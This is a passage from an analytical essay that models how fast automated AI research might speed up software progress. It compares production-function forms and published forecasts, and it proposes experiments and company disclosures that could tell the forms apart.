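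The test also assumes that the new workers can do every research task. In Tadepalli's model, AI that could do only half of the tasks would raise research effort at most about sixfold, however large the workforce.

### Closing the loop

The forecasts so far assume that the enlarged workforce stays the same size. In the software-only loop, the workforce grows with A, so labour after the jump is 1,000 times the 2024 level multiplied by the gain in A since then.

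| Form | What the loop does | Gain in A after one year | Growth back to 1.1 e-folds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant exponents, λ = 1 | reaches an asymptote after 1.8 days | none defined | never |
| CES, ρ = +0.6 | reaches an asymptote after about 10 days | none defined | never |
| Constant exponents, λ = 0.5 | reaches an asymptote after 3.8 months | none defined | never |
| Ceiling at 1,000 times the 2024 level | accelerates, then saturates | 1,000 | after 2 days |
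| Level-dependent β | slows from the start | 140 million | after 18 months |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | slows from the start | 340 | after 21 months |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | slows from the start | 16 | after 11 months |
| CES, ρ = −0.5 | slows from the start | 4.9 | after 7 to 8 months |

The date in the first row comes from the asymptote formula, which gives 1/(0.182 × 1,100) years, or 1.8 days, when λ − β = 0.182 and g = 1,100. Without the jump in labour, the asymptote would be five years away. The jump brings it a thousand times closer because this law puts no limit on how fast a large enough workforce can work.

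A two-day forecast is not credible. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for leading models can take three months or more, so the asymptote would come before a single run had finished. Post-training improvements and shorter runs could reduce the wait, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear by how much.

A delay removes the asymptote, but growth is still very fast. If researchers' improvements raise the number of automated researchers only once a month, the law with λ = 1 has A rising about 200-fold in the first month and 130,000-fold by the end of the second. That is still hard to believe, mainly because λ = 1 lets a thousand times as many researchers do a thousand times as much work each day. With λ = 0.5, the same record gives an asymptote almost four months away, a long time by comparison.

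The ceiling form follows the explosive law almost exactly until it saturates. It reaches 900 times the 2024 level after a day and a half, about six hours later than it would without a ceiling. The ceiling has no visible effect on the historical record or the first day of the explosion, but after that it determines whether growth levels off.

The form with rising β is also surprising. Its returns to labour had already dropped just below the threshold by 2024, so growth slows from the first day and the forecast counts as a fizzle. But growth starts at 1,100 e-folds a year, and A still rises a millionfold within a month. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher whom Davidson and Houlden cite, estimates that a millionfold increase in effective compute might mean 1,000 times as many AI systems, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In this form, ten years of software progress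 takes 11 days. That is as hard to believe as the two-day asymptote, which suggests that assuming unlimited gains from parallel work is a more serious flaw in these forecasts than getting the long run wrong.

### Long-run outcome and near-term size

Whether a loop explodes or fizzles depends on whether growth speeds up or slows down. How much progress would occur in the first year or two also depends on how far growth jumps at the start and how quickly it changes after that.

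For a form that fizzles, there is a simple way to calculate how far A rises before growth falls back to its old pace. If r is now the returns to labour alone with fixed compute, and the exponents are constant, growth is back where it started after

6.9 × r/(1 − r) e-folds

where 6.9 is the logarithm of 1,000. In the Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights, r is 0.5, so A rises by 6.9 e-folds, or a thousandfold, which is more than six years of progress in 21 months. With two thirds of the weight on compute, r is 0.31, and A rises about 24-fold, or nearly three years of progress in a little over 13 months. At r = 0.9 the formula gives 62 e-folds, far beyond the range in which anyone should trust the equation.

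In every form that slows from the start, software progress is fastest in the first months. With the loop closed, the Cobb-Douglas form forecasts three years of progress in three months. With ρ = −0.2, two years of progress take seven months. Even the most pessimistic form in the table, with ρ = −0.5, forecasts one year of progress in six months, double the previous pace.

Conversely, an explosion can be small. If the ceiling were ten times the 2024 level instead of a thousand times, the loop would accelerate sharply and then stop after about two years' worth of progress. The CES form with ρ = −0.2 never accelerates after the jump, but it passes ten times the 2024 level in less than eight months and keeps improving. A forecaster who knew only that the first loop explodes and the second fizzles would probably guess wrong about which one ends with better software.

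If automation made the human trajectory run ten times as fast without changing its shape, the world would see a decade of progress every year. Ord thinks this would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, such as less time to learn from the effects of moderately powerful systems. It would not count as an explosion under any of the equations, because growth would be faster but not accelerating.

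A large gain in A need not bring an equally large change outside AI companies, either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. If algorithmic efficiency keeps making AI better at optimising algorithms but improves its other skills less and less, A can accelerate while the economy barely changes. They consider this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while a shortage of data may limit progress elsewhere. In practice, they expect an uneven acceleration rather than a purely narrow one, since mathematics and much of programming would probably improve along with the algorithms.

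### Davidson and Houlden's range of speed-ups

Published forecasts depend on choices among these forms, though forecasters rarely present them that way. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* comes closest to the thousandfold test. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They then collect estimates of how much faster software would improve.

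| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers' direct guesses | 10 |
| The same researchers, adding up separate sources of speed-up | 28 |
| Researchers' guesses about working with less compute | 21 |
| AI 2027's analysis, for AI that matches the best programmers | 5 |
| AI 2027's analysis, for AI that surpasses the best researchers | 417 |
| A simple Cobb-Douglas calculation | 15 |

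AI 2027 is a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. The direct guesses ranged from 2 to 20 for AI progress as a whole, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden doubled this mean to get a figure for software, assuming that software has supplied half of recent progress.

The Cobb-Douglas calculation gives labour half of the weight and applies a penalty to extra copies working in parallel (λ = 0.6) but not to faster thinking. Thirty times as many researchers then speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of about 15. The total depends a lot on how the 900-fold increase is divided, and would be 7.7 if all of it came from extra copies and 30 if all of it came from faster thinking.

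Davidson and Houlden use speed-ups from 2 to 32 in their simulations, with a median of 8, and describe this range as erring on the low side, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. For a 900-fold rise in labour, a CES form with equal weights and ρ = −1 gives a speed-up of 2, and the Cobb-Douglas form gives 30. The range therefore runs from a very tight compute bottleneck to no bottleneck in the strict sense, but it leaves out the cases in which labour replaces compute easily. Including the constant-exponent law with λ = 1 would have required an upper end of 900.

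In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole intelligence explosion happen twice as fast and doubles its peak pace. A sixteenfold range of speed-ups therefore means a sixteenfold range in how long each stage takes, before any uncertainty about returns or limits. Even their fastest forecasts are slower than some earlier ones. Davidson and Houlden contrast their forecasts with those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 found it plausible that AI would pass from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

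In a CES form with complementary inputs, cutting research labour slows progress far more than raising it by the same factor speeds progress up. One of the arguments they list therefore deserves caution. They suggest that if progress would be very much slower at an AI company with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly, then the opposite change might make it very much faster. Chan and colleagues argue similarly that progress would slow dramatically with a tenth of the researchers.

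| Form (equal weights) | Slowdown with 900 times less labour | Speed-up with 900 times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 30 | 30 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 88 | 10 |
| CES, ρ = −0.5 | 240 | 3.7 |

The more tightly compute limits what extra researchers can do, the more losing researchers hurts output, because chips can't replace them. So we can be sure that a company with hardly any researchers would achieve almost nothing and still know little about whether adding millions would help much.

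### A forecast that starts without a jump

Chan and colleagues assume constant returns, with r staying between 1.2 and 1.9, the range of central estimates for three fields of AI research. They forecast that, if nothing else gets in the way, AI progress will reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months of full automation.

This forecast starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden growth in the workforce, even though they estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. The omission is sensible for this form because, with their average exponents of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a thousandfold jump in labour would speed up research 16,000-fold and bring the asymptote from 19 months away to less than an hour away.

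The 18-month figure also depends on more than r. The constant-exponent law that fits the shared record has r = 1.22, which is inside their range, but its exponents differ by only 0.18 instead of 0.39, and it starts from slower growth. Without a jump, its pace takes 4.5 years to rise tenfold, about three times as long.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts technological progress in general, using exponents from the US economy. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, r is 0.31, far below the threshold for an explosion. The paper still concludes that AI could bring a century of progress in less than a decade.

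Their calculation starts when AI contributes as much research effort as people do. In the conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing, algorithms improve 10,000-fold over the following decade, and the compute for running models grows 1,000-fold. Research effort therefore rises 10-million-fold, or fivefold a year. They find that the level of technology would rise about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years at the usual 1.25% a year. (Solving their equation in continuous time gives about 33-fold, or 280 years, which doesn't affect the argument.)

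A century of progress in a decade takes far less. They calculate that it would be enough for research effort to jump 21.5-fold, which immediately makes progress ten times as fast, and then to grow 40% a year to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Over ten years, effort would rise about 620-fold. A sudden thousandfold jump with no growth afterwards would also be enough. By the same equation, it yields about 130 years of progress in the decade, almost half of it in the first year. This is the clearest case of a form that fizzles and still forecasts enormous change, because the rise in effort is so large compared with the economy's usual few percent a year.

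The forecast assumes that AI's cognitive work can substitute for all research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the need for laboratories, experiments and waiting will slow progress, but they doubt it will prevent a century's progress in a decade. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could raise the average rate of progress on their own, and abundant researchers would design far better experiments and replace many others with simulations.

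The form determines how severe the limits would have to be. Suppose physical inputs stay at today's level and combine with cognitive effort in a CES form with equal weights. If ρ is −0.2, even unlimited cognitive effort raises total effort at most 32-fold, and with the same λ and β, the decade brings at most 54 years of progress. If ρ is −0.5, the maximum is about 20 years. Both figures are large for a single decade but less than a century. Physical inputs would also not stay fixed for ten years.

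In a footnote that credits the point to Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse check their result using the logarithm of research effort instead of a power law. They choose the units so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today in both versions. A 10-million-fold rise in effort then lifts growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times as fast. The power law would have multiplied growth by 180,000, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. A 13-fold increase is just enough for a century of progress in a decade, but the logarithmic version also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With that included, they write, the case "no longer seems clear".

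The power law and the logarithm predict the same effect from a 1% increase in today's research effort. For a thousandfold increase, the power law predicts progress 178 times as fast and the logarithm predicts progress 6 times as fast. A tenfold speedup takes 21.5 times today's effort under the power law and about 160,000 times under the logarithm.

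## What evidence could tell the forms apart?

To tell two forms apart, an experimenter has to take the quantity they treat differently and change it by a large factor while holding everything else constant. The record of past AI progress that both forms fit contains no such comparison.

| Forms to separate | What to observe | How the forms differ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant exponents and CES | Progress after large changes in the ratio of labour to compute | Equal multiples of labour give equal speed-ups under constant exponents and shrinking ones under a CES form with negative ρ |
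| Constant exponents and level-dependent β | Effort per doubling of A, over many doublings | Effort rises by a fixed factor with each doubling, or by a growing factor |
| Constant exponents and a ceiling | Growth at a known effort as A nears the limit | Almost no difference until A is close to a plain ceiling |
| Level-dependent β and a ceiling | Effort per doubling after progress has begun to slow | Effort climbs gradually, or shoots up over the last few doublings |
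| CES and level-dependent β | Extra chips when labour is plentiful | Chips revive progress under CES, but do little if ideas have become hard to find |
| CES and a ceiling | Extra chips when progress has stalled | Chips revive progress under CES, but not at a ceiling |
| CES and a speed limit | A large rise in labour and chips together | Progress speeds up fully under CES, but under a speed limit it has to wait for A to rise |

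An experiment lasting a few months can settle only the comparisons that involve the mix of researchers and chips, because a company can change that mix overnight. The other comparisons depend on changes in A, which take years at the historical pace.

### How large the experiment has to be

Suppose a company multiplies the number of researchers on a problem but leaves their compute unchanged. With λ = 1 and equal weights, progress speeds up by the following factors.

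| Form | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 10 | 100 |
| CES, ρ = +0.6 | 4.6 | 35 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 3.2 | 10 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| CES, ρ = −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Under a labour-only law with λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers would speed up research by a factor of 3.2, and a hundred times as many by a factor of 10. The Cobb-Douglas form gives the same speedups, so adding researchers cannot distinguish the two. A tenfold cut in compute would distinguish them, because it would slow research by a factor of 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas and not at all under the labour-only law.

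Cutting a team's compute is also more practical than enlarging the team, since no company can hire a hundred times as many researchers for a test. In a CES formula, a team with a hundredth of its usual chips has the same ratio of labour to compute as a team with a hundred times the staff, and produces a hundredth of that larger team's research effort. With λ = 1, the team with fewer chips would work at 10% of its normal speed under Cobb-Douglas, 6% if ρ is −0.2 and 3.3% if ρ is −0.5. The equivalence breaks down if the team is too small or has too few chips to run any useful experiment.

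The number of teams needed depends on how much their results vary by chance. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 e-folds, so that about a third of teams do at least 1.65 times better or worse than is typical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each of two groups needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × 0.5 / d)²

teams, where d is the gap between the two predicted speeds in e-folds.

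| Forms compared | Teams per group, tenfold change | Teams per group, hundredfold change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only (λ = 1) and Cobb-Douglas | under 5 | under 5 |
| Cobb-Douglas and ρ = −0.5 | 40 | under 5 |
| ρ = −0.2 and ρ = −0.5 | 120 | 12 |
| Cobb-Douglas and ρ = −0.2 | 230 | 15 |

If results varied twice as much, every number would be four times as large.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the experimenter already knows λ and the weights. A Cobb-Douglas form with 56% of the weight on compute gives the same 2.8-fold speed-up from ten times the labour as the CES form with equal weights and ρ = −0.2. To tell them apart, the experiment has to show that a second tenfold increase in labour speeds up research by a smaller factor than the first, which takes three groups. Each group would need about 190 teams to detect a ρ of −0.2 and about 50 to detect a ρ of −0.5. A company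 with two thousand researchers has only about 400 teams of five, so it could test for strong complementarity with about 150 of them, but it could not cleanly test for mild complementarity, which would take about 570.

### The proposed experiments and surveys

Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and seeing how much each group achieves. Thirty teams of four would cost $9 million in salaries over three months, at the $300,000 a year that METR uses as a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. A company would probably lose more from the research that the teams short of chips fail to do, which may explain why no company has published such an experiment.

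The experiment could understate the importance of compute, because teams short of it can borrow findings from well-supplied colleagues. It could also overstate that importance, because those teams have only three months to invent ways of working with fewer chips.

Ho and Whitfill also suggested scaling experiments, which would test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. The results would help estimate κ, the extent to which better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If small runs predict large ones well, a fixed stock of chips can support a growing number of useful experiments as software improves. Testing 20 algorithmic changes at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the largest run's compute would take about 2.2 times the compute of that run. Stopping at a hundredth would take about a fifth of the largest run's compute, but would miss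 gains that appear only near the scale of the largest runs. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that few organisations have the resources for the full version.

Finally, they propose controlled experiments to measure how much software progress comes from better training data. This matters for every form, because if A's growth depended on a supply of data that is running out, A may not respond to extra researchers in the usual way.

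Cunningham and colleagues would randomise both research labour and compute, but consider this expensive, so they suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of people. METR's runs on the NanoGPT speedrun cost up to $10,000 each, so the 570 runs needed to detect a ρ of −0.2 would cost at most about $6 million. However, an agent soon runs out of improvements it can find, and this could look like a shortage of compute.

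Their proposed survey would be the cheapest source of evidence. It would ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Each form implies a set of answers.

| Form | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only, λ = 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Labour only, λ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Cobb-Douglas, two thirds on compute | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.0 |
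| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.0 |
| CES, ρ = −0.5 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The survey would help estimate λ and the weights. It would provide almost no information about ρ, because no manager can distinguish a 41% improvement from a 37% one. Asking about a hundredfold increase would make the answers differ more, but managers have no experience with increases that large.

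### Spending shares and growth off the steady path

Companies could meet other requests on Cunningham and colleagues' list without running experiments, by publishing figures they already have. These figures include spending on staff, experiments and running AI models for research, as well as the compute used to train models since 2024.

Tracking compute's share of a company's spending over time could reveal ρ. If the company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, that share stays constant under Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0). In the shared record, compute per researcher grows by 0.4 e-folds a year. If the share starts at 50%, three more years of that growth would take it to 44% for ρ = −0.2, 35% for ρ = −0.5 and 67% for ρ = +0.6. These differences are large enough to see in ordinary accounts, but a shortage of chips or a change of strategy could move the share just as much.

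The accounts would also have to separate chips by use, because the same hardware counts as compute when it runs experiments and as labour when it runs AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much is spent on AI models used for research, so the split between labour and compute is becoming harder to measure just as AI labour starts to matter.

They also want to measure returns to research when growth is not steady. Only the ratio λ/β can be estimated from steady growth, but when effort suddenly starts growing faster, the speed of the response depends on λ. Suppose research effort has been growing by 1.17 e-folds a year and A by 1.1, and then the growth rate of effort jumps to 3. Six months later, A grows by 2.1 e-folds a year if λ = 1 and by 1.6 if λ = 0.5. These growth rates are very different, but A itself has risen 2.2-fold in the first case and 2.0-fold in the second.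 To detect that difference, estimates of A would need to be accurate to within a few percent and come from the same months as the data on effort. Existing estimates are far less precise than that.

### Tracking returns as software improves

To find out whether β is constant, we need to know how much effort each doubling of A takes. In the fits to the shared record, the constant β is 0.82 and the rising β had reached 1.04 by 2024. With λ = 1, a 1% improvement after a doubling of A takes 1.8 times as much effort as before if β is 0.82, and 2.1 times as much if it is 1.04. No available measure of research effort could distinguish 1.8 from 2.1. After ten doublings, the required efforts would differ more than fourfold, but ten doublings take over six years at the historical pace.

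METR's data on human work in the NanoGPT speedrun show how easily such a measurement can go wrong. Before January 2025, a 1% improvement cost about $200 in labour. From then on, as training speed more than doubled, it cost roughly $2,500. The increase reflects where the ideas came from more than how far the software had advanced. Early contributors mostly imported known techniques, and METR estimates that an original change takes about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as a copied one. Fitting the Jones law to the whole period would therefore overstate how quickly ideas were getting harder to find.

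Even the steady part of the record allows different conclusions about r. METR estimates the total human effort at about $250,000. A 1% improvement has recently cost about $2,500, or 1% of that total, which gives an r of about 1, the threshold. If the cost of a 1% improvement stays the same, r will rise as the total grows, but if it starts to rise in proportion to cumulative spending, r will stay at about 1. The total also leaves out the earlier research that contributors built on, and including it would raise r.

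Ord's advice to watch how elasticities change has the same problem. A trend in r is informative only if the effort series covers the same people and kinds of ideas throughout. If a company started counting AI agents as researchers halfway through, measured returns would fall suddenly even if nothing else had changed.

Generation times, which Ord also wants companies to report, are easier to measure because a company knows when it finishes each training run. They would help show whether an acceleration is approaching a speed limit. But suppose one loop starts with a six-month round and shortens each later round by 20%. A second loop also starts at six months, but its rounds can never take less than a month, and only the time above that month shrinks, by 24% per round. The fifth round takes 2.5 months in the first loop and 2.7 months in the second. After 20 months of reports, the two are still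 almost impossible to tell apart, although only the first will reach an asymptote, ten months later.

### The surge in AI research labour

AI companies have started to increase research labour much faster than at any time in the record. According to OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of research compute spent on running coding models inside the company grew 100-fold in six months, and internal token use by AI agents grew about 22-fold. These rates equal 9.2 and 6.2 e-folds a year, compared with 0.9 for research labour in the shared record.

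OpenAI acknowledges that these figures alone do not measure research progress. They are also hard to interpret as a rise in labour because the company did not publish the starting level. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, the share must have been at most 1% six months earlier. If AI labour rose 100-fold while human labour and compute for experiments stayed the same, the expected speed-up would depend on how much of the labour AI supplied at the start.

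| AI's part of research labour at the start | Total labour afterwards | Labour only | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 times | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 2.0 times | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 10% | 10.9 times | 10.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

If AI supplied a thousandth of the labour at first, even the largest surge in the history of AI research would barely affect the pace of progress under any form of the production function. The figure would be useful only if OpenAI also published the level of AI labour at the start and the end, the compute left for experiments, the number of researchers, and the gain in algorithmic efficiency over the same months.

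The two growth rates also don't match. If they covered the same work and total research compute did not shrink, each token would now need at least 4.5 times as much compute. Larger models could explain part of this. The token figure also seems to include tokens used by staff outside research, such as sales and finance.

OpenAI also published an index of how well its models do on research tasks. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, scored 57.9%, and its predecessor GPT‑5.5 scored 41.7%. The index measures the quality of AI labour, not how much faster research goes. On one component, an evaluation based on NanoGPT, the cheaper GPT‑5.6 Terra scored 14.5% and Sol only 9.7%, so individual results are probably noisy or depend heavily on the set-up.

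OpenAI says in a separate post that Sol achieved several efficiency gains autonomously. These gains reduce the compute needed to run finished models, not the compute needed to train them. Cunningham and colleagues treat the two as separate quantities, each with its own feedback loop. When models need less compute to run, the same chips provide more AI labour, and they show that this extra loop can make progress accelerate even when the training loop is too weak to do so alone. If a company reported only one combined efficiency figure, readers could not tell which loop was at work.

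### Evidence from Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development and that evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of its figures. Code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

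Writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company considers this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the time taken by the other parts of a process limits the gain from speeding up one part. For example, if writing code took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the engineer would get only 1.8 times as much work done.

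This is evidence that different kinds of labour complement each other, but we can infer little from it about whether researchers can replace chips. The bottleneck would move again if AI took over the reviewing. To connect the code figure to a production function, Anthropic would have to report how long each stage of research took before and after, including time spent waiting for experiments.

A company could instead publish the share of research tasks that AI leads. In Tadepalli's model, AI that does a quarter of the tasks can at most roughly double research effort, however cheap it becomes. The share would therefore give a useful upper bound on that increase, but only if tasks are weighted by the time people would need for them and someone independent decides what counts as leading. If AI systems did the grading, the share could rise just because the grader changed.

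METR's expenditure horizon compares AI labour directly with human labour at the same cost, and METR rechecked the agents' results after each run. Opus 4.8 achieved an improvement of about 1.5% and GPT‑5.5 about 1%, but the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% and 50% of those gains, respectively. The estimates also depend heavily on how much people need to spend to get a 1% improvement. Opus 4.8's horizon is $3,300 if they need $2,500, but $120 if they need $1,000 and $14,400 if they need $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR tested none of the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5, GPT‑5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

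The study combines spending on tokens and spending on experiments, so it cannot show how well one replaces the other. METR comes close to the right comparison when it notes that agents given four groups of GPUs instead of one spent money on tokens about twice as fast because they waited less. Running the agents at several compute budgets and recording the improvement each time would give a direct estimate of ρ for this problem.

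That estimate might not apply to a leading AI company. Two of the speedrun's most prolific contributors spent $3,000–4,000 each on compute across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If their 25 records took as long on average as the six that METR asked about, compute made up about 7% of the combined cost, compared with 59–75% at OpenAI.

### Why self-reported series fit every form

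Even complete figures from one company might not tell the forms apart, because companies expand labour and compute together. Suppose a company has quadrupled its effective labour, doubled its research compute and doubled its research speed. Several forms fit this exactly if we adjust λ, but they imply very different research speeds if labour then rises another hundredfold while compute stays fixed.

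| Form | λ that fits the report | Speed-up from 100 times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 0.50 | 10 |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| CES, ρ = −0.5 | 0.69 | 1.9 |

The shared record has the same weakness, and the surge would extend it by another few e-folds. More data of this kind would reduce the uncertainty only if the ratio of labour to compute changed a lot and at irregular times.

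Companies also choose when to publish and which measures to use. They usually publish when they launch a model, which is when the figures look best, and they change their definitions between launches. If a company published a figure only after a good half-year, the series would show acceleration even if progress were steady. A fixed schedule and a fixed set of measures would remove most of this bias. Outside auditors could check spending, staff numbers and training dates without access to the algorithms.

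Accidental changes in the ratio of labour to compute might be the best source of evidence. If a shipment of chips arrives late, or a company suddenly moves much of its compute from experiments to customers, the ratio changes for reasons unrelated to research progress. Weekly records of experiments and improvements from such periods would come close to a randomised trial without the cost, although a shortage at one company is still a single event.

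### What no test can show in advance

A distant ceiling slows progress too little for anyone to detect. If the maximum is 1,000 times the 2024 level, growth is 10% slower than it would be without a ceiling once A has risen 100-fold, which would lengthen the halving time only from 7.6 to 8.4 months. At the historical pace, with rising effort making up for the harder search, A would then take four more years to reach 90% of the maximum, so researchers would have time to notice the slowdown. After a thousandfold jump in labour with the loop closed and λ = 1, the same rise would take about 12 hours.

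Theory sometimes gives a limit in advance, as it does for low-level code that already uses half of the hardware's capacity. Nobody has such a limit for language models as a whole.

An experiment can miss a speed limit in the same way. Under the simple version of Trammell's equation with labour as the only input, suppose effort is now a thousandth of A in the equation's units. A hundredfold rise in labour would speed up research 91-fold instead of 100-fold, and an experiment would need about 440 teams in each group to detect the difference. A thousandfold rise would speed up research 500-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and a 100,000-fold rise would speed it up less than 1,000-fold. Extrapolating from the hundredfold experiment would overstate the speed-up from a 100,000-fold rise about a hundredfold.

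The elasticity of substitution may also change when labour becomes far more abundant than in any trial. We can extrapolate from an experiment with a hundred times the labour to a thousandfold rise only if nothing else becomes scarce in between.

The nature of the labour may change too. Tests can use people and present AI systems, but the forecasts concern systems that could do all the research, and these might design experiments that no current researcher would think of. Poor returns from today's agents would be evidence about agents of their ability, and the next generation's returns could differ. Tests on successive generations would narrow the uncertainty, but the most important result would come from the first system able to do all the research, and by then the change being forecast would already have begun.
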